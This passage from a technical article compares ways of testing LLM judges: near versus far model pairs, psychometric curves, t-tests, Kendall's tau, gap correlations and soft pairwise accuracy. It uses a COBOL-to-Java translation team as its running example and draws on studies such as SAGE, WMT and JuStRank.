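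The team should report that range of judge quality instead of a single figure. If the range is too wide to be useful, the team can test all its judges on the same pairs of models and claim only that one judge is better than another. An error in the estimated distance between models doesn't change the order of the judges, unless a judge favours one model's outputs.

But the order doesn't show whether even the best judge is good enough. If LaaJMeter's table applied to the bank's translators at a distance of 5 plus or minus 1, judge A, at 78%, would rank ahead of judge B, at 69%, at every distance in that range. A could still be as good as L4, which is unreliable on 32 of 100 items, or as poor as L7, which is unreliable on 56.

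## Choosing model pairs: close together or far apart

A team with several translators can choose which two to use in its ordering test, and researchers disagree about which choice reveals more about a judge. Some favour translators close in quality, because only a good judge can tell two decent translations apart, while any judge can tell a good one from a terrible one. Others favour translators far apart in quality, because every judge is close to guessing when two outputs are nearly equal. They think mistakes about very unequal outputs are the ones that show a judge is bad.

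### The case for near pairs

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced SAGE, which tests judges without human labels by checking whether their verdicts are consistent. It has 650 questions with six answers each. In the easy version, the answers come from six models ranging from Gemini 2.5 Pro down to Llama 3.2 1B. In the hard version, all six come from Gemini 2.5 Flash, so they are much closer in quality. Each judge compares every pair of answers in both orders, and its inconsistency is the share of pairs on which the two verdicts don't match.

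| | Easy version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|
| Most consistent judge | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Average of 13 judges | 14.7% | 41.3% |
| Least consistent judge | 27.9% | 57.3% |
| Human annotators | 14.5% | 33.2% |

Feng and colleagues report that inconsistency rose by roughly 200%, or about tripled. The gap between the best and worst judges also grew, from 21 points to 32. This supports the idea that differences between judges are easier to see when the answers are close in quality than when they are far apart.

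The order of the judges hardly changed, though. Their scores on the two versions have a rank correlation of 0.89, so a team choosing among these 13 judges would make much the same choice with either version.

People also had more trouble with the hard version. Twenty graduate-level annotators averaged 7.3 minutes per comparison on the easy version and 10.4 minutes on the hard one, and their inconsistency more than doubled. Different people saw the two orders of each pair, so the annotators' inconsistency includes disagreements between people and isn't directly comparable with the judges'. Still, some of the judges' inconsistency on the hard version is probably due to the answers being similar in quality.

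Usami and colleagues report a case in which the judges differed only on near pairs. For each of ten tasks, they prepared a series of answers that met more and more of five requirements. When the better answer met one more requirement than the other, Llama 3.1 8B chose it 61% of the time, Qwen2.5-32B 94% and Qwen2.5-14B 100%. When it met five more, all three judges chose it every time.

### The case for far pairs

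Brocai and Becker base their argument on the Bradley–Terry model. If *i* is stronger than *j*, the model implies that:

$$\log P(i \text{ beats } j) - \log P(j \text{ beats } i) = \theta_i - \theta_j$$

Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make the observed verdicts most probable. In the equation, flipping one verdict changes the log of that probability by the gap in strength. If the gap is 0.2, the stronger text should win 55% of the time, so a win for the weaker one is hardly surprising. If the gap is 3, the stronger text should win 95% of the time, and a flipped verdict has 15 times the effect. Measures that give every pair equal weight therefore overweight errors that barely affect the final ranking.

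Brocai and Becker illustrated this with simulated judges that all agreed with a simulated human on exactly 60% of pairs and differed only in where their disagreements fell. Judges that disagreed mostly on far pairs ranked the items much less accurately than those whose disagreements were evenly spread. When the researchers raised the agreement above 60%, all the rankings became more accurate and the differences between them shrank.

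They found a similar pattern in the six small judges and two sets of human-rated texts described earlier. They measured each judge's ranking accuracy by turning its verdicts into a ranking and comparing it with the human ranking. Ranking accuracy had a correlation of 0.90 with consistency on the quarter of pairs with the largest gaps. For the quarter with the smallest gaps, the correlation was 0.25 and not statistically significant.

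Gemma 3 4B is the extreme case. It kept its choice on only 9% of the nearest pairs of school texts, compared with 72% for GPT-5.4-nano. Yet its ranking correlated at 0.68 with the teachers', almost the same as GPT-5.4-nano's 0.69.

These correlations rest on only 12 data points, six judges on two sets of educational texts. Calculating them separately for each set gives a more mixed picture:

| Correlation with ranking accuracy | School texts | Student essays |
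|---|---|---|
| Consistency on far pairs | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| Consistency on near pairs | 0.03 | 0.83 |

Each figure is very rough because there are only six judges per set. Near pairs were uninformative only on the school texts, so the evidence that far pairs matter is stronger than the evidence that near pairs don't. Brocai and Becker expect near pairs to become more important as judges improve.

Far pairs can also expose a weakness in a much stronger model. In *Scientific Discovery under Validation Congestion via Multi-Fidelity Pairwise Rankings*, Wijaya, Lo and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 compare molecules on three properties, such as solubility, for which they had measured values. It did little better than chance when the values were close, which might only have meant that those pairs were hard. But it was right on only about 65% of the pairs with the largest gaps, so it isn't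 true for this task that any judge can tell far pairs apart.

### Near texts and near models

The near pairs in Brocai and Becker and in the hard version of SAGE are pairs of texts, whereas an ordering test uses a pair of models. Two models that are close on average can still write very different outputs on a given item.

Suppose the stronger translator leads by an average of 0.5 points, with a standard deviation of 2 across items. On about a third of items, the two translations differ by more than 2 points, so a decent judge should usually be able to tell which is better. But on nearly a third of those items, the weaker model produced the better translation, and a judge that correctly scores that translation higher loses credit.

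Over all items, the ceiling for this pair of models is 60%. Judges A and B from the earlier worked example, with noise of 1 and 3, would score 58% and 54%. We can learn little about the judges from scores this close together. Many of the individual comparisons are easy, but the test's answer key is wrong on 40% of the items.

In the hard version of SAGE, one model wrote all the answers, so the distance between models is zero and an ordering test has no better model to use. Feng and colleagues instead measure consistency, which needs no answer key, but a judge that always preferred the longer answer would be perfectly consistent.

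A team can make two texts that are close in quality but have a known order by inserting one small error into a good translation. The damaged copy will rarely be the better of the two. REFINE's second round, which compared summaries with smaller quality gaps, also used damaged copies instead of outputs from two similar models.

### Which distance separates judges best

We can work out which distance is best for comparing judges from Amram and colleagues' simulation results, although they don't discuss the question themselves. The table shows how far L1, their best judge, scores above L10, their worst. The last column gives the number of items each judge would need to mark for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level, if the judges mark separate sets of items.

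| Distance in steps | L1 minus L10 | Items needed per judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.6 points | 640 |
| 2 | 13.2 points | 190 |
| 4 | 15.7 points | 110 |
| 6 | 16.6 points | 90 |
| 8 | 15.6 points | 80 |
| 10 | 14.5 points | 80 |

The nearest pair of models is by far the worst at separating the judges. The gap between the judges' scores, in percentage points, is largest at distance 6, but the farther pairs need no more items to tell the judges apart, because scores closer to 100% vary less by chance. In this simulation, choosing models too close together is a much bigger mistake than choosing them somewhat too far apart, which does little harm.

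The best distance also depends on the judges. The four best, L1 to L4, are 5.9 points apart at distance 2 but 4.6 at distance 10, because good judges' scores bunch together near 100% on far pairs. The four worst, L7 to L10, are 4.2 points apart at distance 2 and 5.6 at distance 10, because poor judges' scores bunch together near 50% on near pairs.

Under the formula for the ordering score, a small change in a judge's noise moves its score most when the score is about 84%. After allowing for sampling error, the change is easiest to detect when the score is about 94%. As a rough guide, a team comparing two judges could therefore look for a pair of models on which both judges score between 80% and 95%.

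The formula also shows that models can be too far apart to distinguish the judges. The gap between judges A and B peaks at about 15 points when the models are 3.3 points apart, and it falls below one point when they are 12 points apart. The judges' scores in LaaJMeter's table don't get nearly that close, since the worst judge still scores only 80% at distance 10.

### Evidence from real judges

A study of leaderboards found a similar advantage for mid-ranked models. Some leaderboards compare every model with one fixed model, called the anchor, because comparing all possible pairs costs too much. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) tried 22 models as the anchor on 750 prompts to see which gave the most accurate ranking. They compared each ranking with one based on all possible pairs.

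With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the ranking had a Kendall's tau of 0.96 when the anchor was Gemma 3 27B, a mid-ranking model, and 0.82 when it was o3, the strongest model. According to the judge, o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so comparisons with o3 on those prompts don't help rank the other models. Very weak anchors cause the same problem because they lose to every other model on too many prompts.

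Don-Yehiya and colleagues were choosing an anchor, a model used to help rank other models, so their results apply to ordering tests only by analogy. In an ordering test, the equivalent of an uninformative anchor is an item that every judge gets right, which doesn't help separate the judges. The researchers also found that ten prompts were enough to identify the least informative anchors. A team could run a similar pilot on a few dozen items and drop any pair of models on which all its judges score close to 50% or 100%.

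Research on preference cycles, in which a judge places X above Y, Y above Z and Z above X, gives some support to both sides. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured how often two judges contradicted themselves in this way when comparing three models' answers to the same prompt:

| Judge | Three models far apart | Three models close together |
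|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 4.0% | 8.5% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 21.4% | 20.9% |

GPT-4-Turbo contradicted itself about twice as often when the models were close, as advocates of near pairs would expect. But the gap between the two judges was wider with the far models, at 17 points instead of 12, because GPT-3.5-Turbo did badly whether the models were close or far apart. Position bias affected more than 96% of its prompts, so a bigger difference in quality did little to improve its results.

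This evidence is limited because each column comes from one set of three models and both judges are now old. But it shows how model pairs that are far apart can reveal when a judge's verdicts depend mainly on something other than quality.

### What the judge is for

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Brocai and Becker ask whether a judge can rank a whole set of texts, and mistakes on far pairs damage such a ranking most. Feng and colleagues also consider judges that choose among several answers from one model, either to train it or to decide which answer to show a user. Those answers are often similar, so a judge that does well only on far pairs is of little use for this.

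In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts and counted the highest-scoring answer as its choice. Three of the answers came from Llama 3.3 70B and the fourth from a larger Llama model. Across all the answers, GPT-5's scores had a moderate correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, but its choices achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that a perfect judge would have achieved.

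Much of the overall correlation came from differences between prompts. Some prompts led to poor answers from every model, and GPT-5 gave those answers low marks. This raised the overall correlation but didn't help GPT-5 choose among answers to the same prompt, where the correlation was only 0.27. GPT-5 also gave both answers the same mark in about two-thirds of the pairs it had to choose between.

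An ordering test avoids the first problem because it compares outputs within each item. It can still overstate how well a judge performs if the models are far apart. When GPT-5 compared two answers side by side, its accuracy rose from 66% on small gaps to 94% on large ones. A team that tested it only on large gaps would greatly overestimate its accuracy on similar answers.

Ties are another difficulty with near pairs. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, a study of judges that rate search results, found that ties became more common as the two passages got closer in quality. The judges seldom preferred the worse passage. A judge's score on near pairs may therefore depend heavily on whether the tester gives a tie no credit, half credit or full credit.

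The bank team mainly wants to know whether each version of its translator is better on average than the last. It should test its judges on two versions far enough apart in quality that the worse one rarely produces the better translation, even if the versions it compares later are closer. A judge that reliably orders individual translations can detect a small average improvement if there are enough items. If the team also wants the judge to pick the best of several translations of the same block, it should add pairs of nearly identical translations, one with errors inserted.

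### Plotting the score against distance

A team that has the resources to test several distances can use both near and far pairs, and plot each judge's ordering score against the distance between the models.

Psychophysics, the study of how perception depends on physical stimuli, has long used curves of this kind. In a typical experiment, a person repeatedly lifts two weights and says which is heavier, with larger and smaller differences between them. The curve that relates the person's performance to the size of the stimulus, here the difference in weight, is called the psychometric function. Wichmann and Hill (2001), in *The psychometric function*, describe how to fit it to data. In an ordering test, the judge replaces the person, and model distance replaces the difference in weight.

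*Performance metrics for an application-driven selection and optimization of psychophysical sampling procedures* gives the standard form of the function:

$$\psi(x) = \gamma + (1-\gamma-\lambda)\,F(x)$$

Here *x* is the size of the stimulus and *F* is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The guess rate, γ, is the score when there is nothing to detect, or 50% with two choices. The lapse rate, λ, is the error rate that remains however large the stimulus is. For example, a person might press the wrong button, or a judge might misread a COBOL command that appears in many programs.

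The earlier formula for the ordering score is a curve of this type with no lapses. Adding them gives:

$$\text{ordering score} = 0.5 + (0.5-\lambda)\left[2\,\Phi\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{s^2+2\sigma^2}}\right)-1\right]$$

When λ is 0, this reduces to the original formula. The score starts at 50% when the models are equally good and levels off at 100% minus the lapse rate.

Two numbers summarise most of what a team needs from the curve. The first is the threshold, the distance between the models at which the judge reaches a chosen score. *Perception of saccadic reaction time*, a study of how people perceive the delay before their own eye movements, uses 75%, the conventional threshold for a task with two choices. If *s* is 2, judge A reaches 75% when the models are 1.7 points apart and judge B when they are 3.2 points apart. An error-free judge would need 1.3 points, because of the reversals.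 The second is the score at which the curve flattens out, which shows how often the judge makes mistakes even on very unequal outputs.

Suppose the team also has a judge C, which is as precise as A on most items but gets 12% wrong however far apart the models are. Its curve crosses judge B's:

| Model distance | Judge B (noise 3, no lapses) | Judge C (noise 1, 12% lapses) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 62% |
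| 2 | 67% | 72% |
| 4 | 80% | 84% |
| 6 | 90% | 87% |
| 8 | 96% | 88% |

A team that tested only a near pair would choose C, and one that tested only a far pair would choose B, and each would be right for the distance it tested. With the whole curve, the team can see that C is better at distinguishing similar models but has a weakness that persists even when the models are far apart. To find the cause, it can look through C's mistakes on the farthest pair, where reversals are rare and so almost all the mistakes come from the judge.

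A judge can score below 100% on the farthest pair without having lapses. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* points out that errors on the easiest stimuli can also come from low sensitivity or too narrow a range of stimuli. Claude Opus 5.5's 65% on the molecules with the largest gaps could have any of these causes. If the team has bad enough outputs, it should keep adding farther pairs until the score stops rising.

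It is also useful to test judges on pairs with little or no difference in quality. Usami and colleagues gave their three judges pairs of answers that met the same requirements in different words, so the right verdict was a tie. Qwen2.5-14B picked a winner 99% of the time and Qwen2.5-32B only 26%, although both did well when there was a real difference. A team checking whether a new version differs from the last would have good reason to prefer Qwen2.5-32B.

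### Drawing the curve in practice

The bank team could use five versions of its translator, which form ten pairs. If each version translates the same 200 blocks and a judge marks each translation separately, 1,000 marks are enough to compute an ordering score for all ten pairs. A judge that compares translations side by side would need 4,000 comparisons to cover every pair in both orders, so the team might use only three or four pairs, spaced from close together to far apart.

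Scores from pairs that share a version are not independent, because one unusually poor version affects four of the ten pairs. To account for chance differences between items, the team can resample blocks, or whole programs if several blocks come from each, and redraw all the curves each time. This shows how often two judges' curves switch order.

The team still has to estimate the distances along the bottom of the graph. If it overestimates them all by the same proportion, both judges' thresholds will be too high by that proportion, but the curves will keep their order and still cross at the same pair of models. Absolute claims, such as a threshold of two points, need accurate distances.

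A dip in the curve could also reflect the kind of improvement rather than its size, for example if one version mainly improves CICS calls and the judge knows little about CICS. Where possible, the team should test two or three pairs at about the same distance before attributing a dip to distance.

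## Other statistics for comparing judges, and what they do about distance

An ordering score rises as the two models get further apart, whichever judge gives the marks. Other statistics computed from the same marks may depend less on distance. Amram and colleagues tried two that need no human labels, a t-test and a rank correlation, on LaaJMeter's simulated judges, which range from L1 (the best) to L10 (the worst).

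### The t-test

A t-test asks whether a judge's average mark differs between two models by more than chance would explain. On each item, the tester subtracts the weaker model's mark from the stronger model's. If these gaps have an average of *g* and a standard deviation of *d* over *n* items, then:

$$t = \frac{g}{d/\sqrt{n}}$$

A large *t* gives a small *p*-value. The hope is that a good judge will find a significant difference between the models and a poor one won't. The simulated *p*-values show how quickly that hope fails:

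| Distance in steps | L1 | L5 | L10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

Once the distance exceeds 2, the difference is significant, or within rounding of significance, even for L10. Amram and colleagues conclude that the t-test is unsuitable for meta-evaluation.

The √*n* in the formula causes this. From the simulation's design, L10's gaps at distance 4 should have a standard deviation of about 6.6 points. Averaging over 100 items gives a standard error of 0.66, and the true gap is 2 points, so *t* is about 3. For L1, *t* is about 6.7. The judges are very different, but both pass. With more items, a poor judge passes even on a near pair. At distance 1, L10's *t* is about 0.8 on 100 items and 2.5 on 1,000.

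Dividing *t* by √*n* removes the effect of the number of items and leaves *g*/*d*. This has the same form as the fraction in the ordering score formula, so it depends on distance in the same way.

A significant result therefore shows that the models differ and that the judge can detect the difference on average, but it doesn't show much about how good the judge is. A failure is more informative. If a judge finds no significant difference between two translators that are far apart in quality, even with several hundred items, the bank team can't use that judge to compare versions.

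### Kendall's τ between two models' marks

Amram and colleagues' second statistic is Kendall's τ, which runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. They rank the 100 items by the judge's marks for one model's outputs, rank them again by its marks for the other model's outputs, and compare the rankings. If *C* pairs of items come in the same order in both rankings and *D* pairs in opposite orders, and there are no ties, then:

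$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{C+D}$$

They reason that some inputs are harder than others for any model, so the items should keep roughly the same order. A noisy judge will scramble that order. The results depend much more on the judge than on the distance:

| Distance in steps | L1 | L3 | L5 | L10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| 7 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
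| 10 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.45 |

L3 at distance 4 and L10 at distance 10 had the same ordering score of about 80%, but their τ values were 0.67 and 0.45. Amram and colleagues suggest that a τ of about 0.70 is enough to tell good judges from poor ones, even when the tester knows the distance only roughly.

The number of judges that meet the threshold varies somewhat with distance, but much less than it does with a fixed pass mark on the ordering score. Three judges reach 0.70 at distance 1, two at distance 4, one at distance 7 and none at distance 10.

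### A judge that reads only the input

τ has a serious weakness that the simulation can't reveal, because every simulated judge bases its marks on the quality of the output. Imagine a judge that estimates how hard each block of COBOL is to translate and never looks at the Java. It gives both translations of a block the same mark, so the two rankings are identical and τ is 1. No judge could do better, and this one knows nothing about the translations.

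This judge ties on every item, so the ordering score detects the problem only if the tester doesn't count ties as wins. Under Amram and colleagues' weak rule, the judge would get a perfect score on both their ordering experiment and their τ test. The t-test would detect the problem because the judge's average gap is zero.

Adding some random error to the marks gets rid of the ties but hardly helps τ. If true quality varies across items with a standard deviation of *v*, the stronger model leads by the same amount on every item, and a judge has noise σ, then for normally distributed marks:

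$$\tau = \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\left(\frac{v^2}{v^2+\sigma^2}\right)$$

With *v* = 5, τ is 0.82 both for the earlier judge A, whose noise is 1, and for a judge that scores only the difficulty of the input, with the same spread and random error.

*WMT*, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation, has tested judges like this. Its tests compare metrics, programs that score translations and so do the same job as judges. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) describes "sentinel" metrics in the 2024 test that were each given only part of the information they needed. One scored every translation from the source text alone, so a sound method of comparing metrics should rank it low.

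Such a metric can still have some success because the source text carries information about how well a model will translate it. *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty* (2025) compared ways of predicting difficulty without seeing a translation. A trained predictor, Sentinel-src-24, scored 0.246, against 0.404 for an ideal predictor limited to the source text. GPT-4o scored only 0.090, so a general language model doesn't necessarily predict difficulty well. But a judge that consistently mistakes long programs for hard ones also gets a high τ, because a high τ doesn't require correct predictions.

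τ also ignores which model is better. A judge that marked every output from the stronger model five points too low would have the same τ as before, although it might now put the weaker model first on nearly every item.

### When a good judge gets a low τ

An error-free judge can fall below the 0.70 threshold if the two models find different items difficult. In the earlier ten-item example, a perfectly reliable expert marked both translators. Of the 45 pairs of items, 16 come in the same order for both translators, 13 come in opposite orders, and 16 involve a tie. τ is only 0.08 after the usual adjustment for ties.

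This problem hardly arises in LaaJMeter, whose models do well and badly on mostly the same items.

A judge's τ also depends on how much the items vary in quality. When they vary little, with *v* = 1, judge A's τ falls from 0.82 to 0.33, below the 0.53 that judge B, whose noise is 3, gets on items with *v* = 5. Whether a judge passes a fixed threshold for τ therefore depends on the spread of the items, much as passing a fixed threshold for the ordering score depends on the distance between the models.

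A team that uses τ should run both judges on the same items and report their ordering scores alongside τ, with half credit for ties. It can also run a control by asking the judge to predict a mark from the COBOL alone. If the control's τ is close to the judge's usual τ, then τ gives little evidence that the judge is reading the Java. A high τ counts in a judge's favour only when its ordering score is clearly above 50%.

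### Comparing gaps instead of marks

With some human marks, a team can remove the effects of both the input's difficulty and the distance between the models. In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) compare the difference between people's marks for two outputs with the difference between a metric's marks for the same outputs. Anything that depends only on the input adds equally to both outputs' marks, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

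The prediction-powered saving ratio (PPSR) is the squared correlation *r*² between the two sets of gaps for each pair of systems, averaged over all pairs. It estimates how much human marking a team could save by combining the metric's scores with a smaller human sample. A value of 0.4 means people would have about 40% fewer items to mark.

A correlation doesn't change when every gap grows by the same amount, so model distance drops out. Under the earlier assumptions, and with error-free human marks:

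$$r^2 = \frac{s^2}{s^2+2\sigma^2}$$

As before, *s* is the spread of the stronger model's lead across items. With *s* = 2, judge A gets 0.67 and judge B gets 0.18, whatever the distance between the models. In the earlier example, both judges had an ordering score of 79% because B's pair of models was further apart than A's.

If an expert has already marked both translations of 30 blocks to estimate the distance, the bank team can use the same marks to calculate *r*². Thirty items give only a rough estimate, with 95% intervals of about 0.42 to 0.83 for A and 0.01 to 0.46 for B, but that may be enough to tell the two apart. The expert's errors would lower both *r*² values.

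Gao and colleagues warn against reading their ratio as agreement with people. Squaring removes the sign, so a judge that reversed every gap perfectly would score 1. The formula also removes any constant preference for one model, along with the distance. It still includes the spread, so judge B would score 0.67 if *s* were 6 instead of 2.

### Many models: pairwise accuracy

A team with many models can ask whether a judge ranks them correctly. Machine translation researchers have studied this question since the 2000s. *To Ship or Not to Ship* (Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues, 2021) argued that people mostly use metrics to decide which of two systems is better, so a test of metrics should measure how often that decision is right.

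They had 2.3 million human marks for 4,380 translation systems at Microsoft. For each pair of systems, they averaged the marks over all sentences and checked whether the metric and the people put the same system ahead:

$$\text{pairwise accuracy} = \frac{\text{pairs of systems in the same order}}{\text{all pairs of systems}}$$

Pairwise accuracy is similar to an ordering score, but it counts each pair of systems once, after averaging over items, while an ordering score counts individual items. When there are no ties, it is a rescaled version of Kendall's τ between the two rankings of systems, since τ equals twice the pairwise accuracy minus 1.

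Averaging makes the order much easier to get right. In LaaJMeter's design, L10 should put the averages of two models in the right order about 78% of the time at distance 1 and more than 99% of the time at distance 4. L1 should do so about 97% of the time even at distance 1. Pairwise accuracy would therefore separate these judges only on very near pairs, for the same reason the t-test stops separating them.

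Some of the systems at Microsoft were so similar that chance could have decided which one people preferred. Kocmi and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis without the pairs of systems whose human marks didn't differ significantly under Wilcoxon's signed-rank test. The table shows results for COMET, a neural network trained on human marks, and BLEU, which counts the word sequences that a translation shares with a reference translation.

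| Pairs kept | Number | COMET | BLEU | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3,344 | 83.4% | 74.6% | 8.8 |
| Human *p* below 0.05 | 1,717 | 96.5% | 88.2% | 8.3 |
| Human *p* below 0.001 | 1,176 | 99.2% | 94.6% | 4.6 |
| Human *p* from 0.001 to 0.05 | 541 | 90.6% | 74.3% | 16.3 |

Dropping unclear pairs raises every metric's accuracy, much as moving to a far pair raises every judge's ordering score. COMET's accuracy, for example, is 83% on one set of pairs and 99% on another. The gap between COMET and BLEU is widest in the last row, which leaves out both the unclear pairs and the easiest ones. The order of the metrics stayed nearly the same throughout. Kocmi and colleagues report that it did not change, but Prism-src rose from 11th of 12 on all pairs to 7th on the pairs in the last row.

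### Soft pairwise accuracy

Dropping pairs requires a cut-off, and a pair just short of it counts for nothing. Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics*, keep every pair and compare how confident the people and the metric are:

$$\text{SPA} = \frac{2}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i<j} \left(1-\left|p^h_{ij}-p^m_{ij}\right|\right)$$

*N* is the number of systems, and *p*<sup>h</sup> and *p*<sup>m</sup> are *p*-values from the human marks and the metric's marks. Each *p*-value comes from randomly swapping the marks of systems *i* and *j* on each sentence, repeating this 1,000 times, and counting how often the average gap is at least as large as the real one. A value near 0 means confidence that *i* is better, a value near 1 that *j* is better, and 0.5 means no visible difference.

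Suppose people rate translator P slightly above Q, and R clearly below both. Judge D also rates R clearly worst but puts Q slightly ahead of P. Judge E ranks all three in the same order as people do, but sees a clear gap between P and Q and hardly any between Q and R.

| Pair | Human *p* | D's *p* | E's *p* | D's credit | E's credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P over Q | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
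| P over R | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Q over R | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| **Average** | | | | **0.94** | **0.75** |

Pairwise accuracy gives E 100% and D 67%. If the team drops the pair that people can't separate, both judges score 100%. Soft pairwise accuracy puts D well ahead. D seems the better choice here, because its only mistake is on a pair that another round of human marking might reverse.

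Soft pairwise accuracy also produces fewer ties between metrics. With three systems, ordinary pairwise accuracy can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. In a 2022 English–German test with 14 systems, Thompson and colleagues found that pairwise accuracy gave 21 metrics only 11 different values, while the soft version gave each metric its own. Across six datasets, the soft version produced 31% more significant differences between metrics, and its rankings changed less when they left systems out. WMT adopted it in 2024.

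Soft pairwise accuracy doesn't remove the effect of distance. When systems are far apart, the human and metric *p*-values both approach 0, and good and poor judges alike get nearly full credit. Adding items has the same effect. A judge that can't tell any of the systems apart, with a *p*-value of 0.5 on every pair, would still score 0.64 in the example, and higher in a set with more close pairs. Gao and colleagues call the statistic a heuristic, because a *p*-value doesn't measure the size of a difference.

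### Errors in the human ranking

These comparisons treat people's ranking as correct, but it comes from a limited number of marks. In *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, Wei and Jia (2021) estimated the effect by resampling human marks from WMT and a collection of summaries. On both, a metric that always identified the truly better system would still seem wrong on about 5% of pairs. They recommend reporting this limit next to the metrics' scores.

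A metric's error rate isn't inflated by that much. BERTScore disagreed with the human ranking on 10.2% of the WMT pairs, and Wei and Jia estimated its true error rate at 8.6%. When human ratings didn't clearly separate two systems, the metric's scores often didn't either, so errors in the human ranking counted in the metric's favour about as often as against it.

Wei and Jia describe human marks as unbiased but variable and metrics as biased but steady, so a metric can be more reliable when few people have marked a pair. They estimate that BERTScore was as accurate as about 600 human marks per system. Detecting a difference of one point on a 100-point scale would take at least 10,000 marks, even from annotators who made no random errors. All of this assumes that people share no bias, which Wei and Jia acknowledge is doubtful for the crowdworkers in their data.

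### The choice of systems

The distance between models is only one feature of a test set that can change the result. Deviyani and Diaz (2025), in *Contextual Metric Meta-Evaluation by Measuring Local Metric Accuracy*, tested metrics on outputs they had damaged, for example by dropping a word or swapping two. They calculated each metric's accuracy separately for each translation system that produced the originals.

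Both the accuracies and the ranking of the metrics changed from one system to another, though the ranking changed less often for speech recognition metrics. In English–German translation, metrics were worst at spotting damage to translations that were already poor, so a judge may have more trouble comparing two weak translators than two strong ones the same distance apart.

The kind of difference between systems also matters. Human scores at WMT combine adequacy (how well a translation conveys the source) with fluency (how natural it sounds). Shayegh, Peter and colleagues (2025), in *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?*, found that in 26% to 33% of system pairs, the system with better adequacy had worse fluency. The systems varied about three times as much in adequacy as in fluency, so adequacy largely decided the human ranking, and metrics that focus on adequacy looked best.

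To see how much this mattered, they built artificial systems from real translations. For each sentence, one system received the most adequate translation, the next received the second most adequate, and so on. They built another set the same way for fluency. On the combined set, CometKiwi 22 XXL fell from first place to seventh in pairwise accuracy and a version of MetricX rose from seventh to third, although neither metric had changed.

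No real system writes the best translation of every sentence, though, so the new ranking isn't necessarily the right one. Shayegh and Kazemi (2026), in *Mind Which Bird You Favour*, make this criticism and give real systems different weights instead. They define the balance of a set as:

$$\beta = \frac{\text{variance in adequacy}}{\text{variance in adequacy}+\text{variance in fluency}}$$

β was about 0.84 for English–German in 2023 and 0.69 in 2024, calculated from the variances that Shayegh and colleagues report. The tester chooses a target for β, and an algorithm finds the most even system weights that achieve it. Each pair of systems counts in proportion to the product of their weights.

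Shayegh and Kazemi don't claim that any value is correct, because nobody knows how translation systems in general are distributed. Weighting also can't create differences between systems, so if every pair differs mainly in adequacy, no set of weights will give fluency the larger share.

Similarly, if the bank team's translators differ mostly in how idiomatic their Java is, a judge that favors idiomatic code will do well even if it misses logic errors. The team should check how its translators differ before trusting a ranking of judges based on their output.

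Systems that a metric helped to select are a special problem. Microsoft's developers used BLEU to decide which new models to send for human evaluation. Kocmi and colleagues compared pairs of these in-house models with pairs that included another company's system:

| Pairs | Number | BLEU | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two in-house models | 161 | 99.4% | 98.1% |
| In-house and outside model | 246 | 90.7% | 98.4% |

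BLEU came first on the in-house pairs and well behind COMET on the others. This is probably because models with lower BLEU scores never reached the human annotators, so most of BLEU's mistakes were missing from the data. Kocmi and colleagues note that the in-house pairs may also have been easy for every metric. Either way, a team that has used a judge to choose which versions of a translator to keep shouldn't test the judge on those versions.

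### JuStRank: 48 judges and 63 systems

Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024), in *JuStRank*, applied system ranking to language-model judges on a large scale. They collected answers from 63 systems to 500 instructions and had 48 judges score them. Eight judges were reward models. The other 40 came from ten language models, each asked in four ways:

- for a score from 0 to 100;
- for one of five labels from "Very Bad" to "Very Good";
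- for a yes or no to whether the answer was good, with the probability of "yes" as the score;
- for a comparison with GPT-4's answer to the same instruction.

They turned each judge's scores into a ranking of the systems and compared it with a gold ranking from votes on Chatbot Arena. Qwen2.5-72B, using the five labels, came closest, with a Kendall's τ of 0.83, equivalent to ordering about 91% of pairs correctly. URM, a reward model with only 8 billion parameters, reached 0.82, as did GPT-4o.

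The published leaderboard shows each model's best result across several ways of prompting and of combining scores, all tested against the same gold ranking, so 0.83 is probably a little too high. The 63 systems also vary widely in ability, and the figure would probably be lower if only the strongest were included.

The way the researchers asked for a verdict mattered almost as much as the choice of judge model. Scoring or labeling answers produced better rankings than comparing them with GPT-4's answers, except when GPT-4o was the judge. This doesn't settle whether comparing two systems directly is better in an ordering test, because the researchers compared every system with the same fixed answer.

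Judges that did well on RewardBench, which tests choices between single answers, weren't always good at ranking systems. Part of the mismatch may come from different prompts, or from developers tuning reward models for RewardBench. But some mismatch is likely anyway, because a ranking depends on how a judge's errors are spread across systems as well as on how many it makes.

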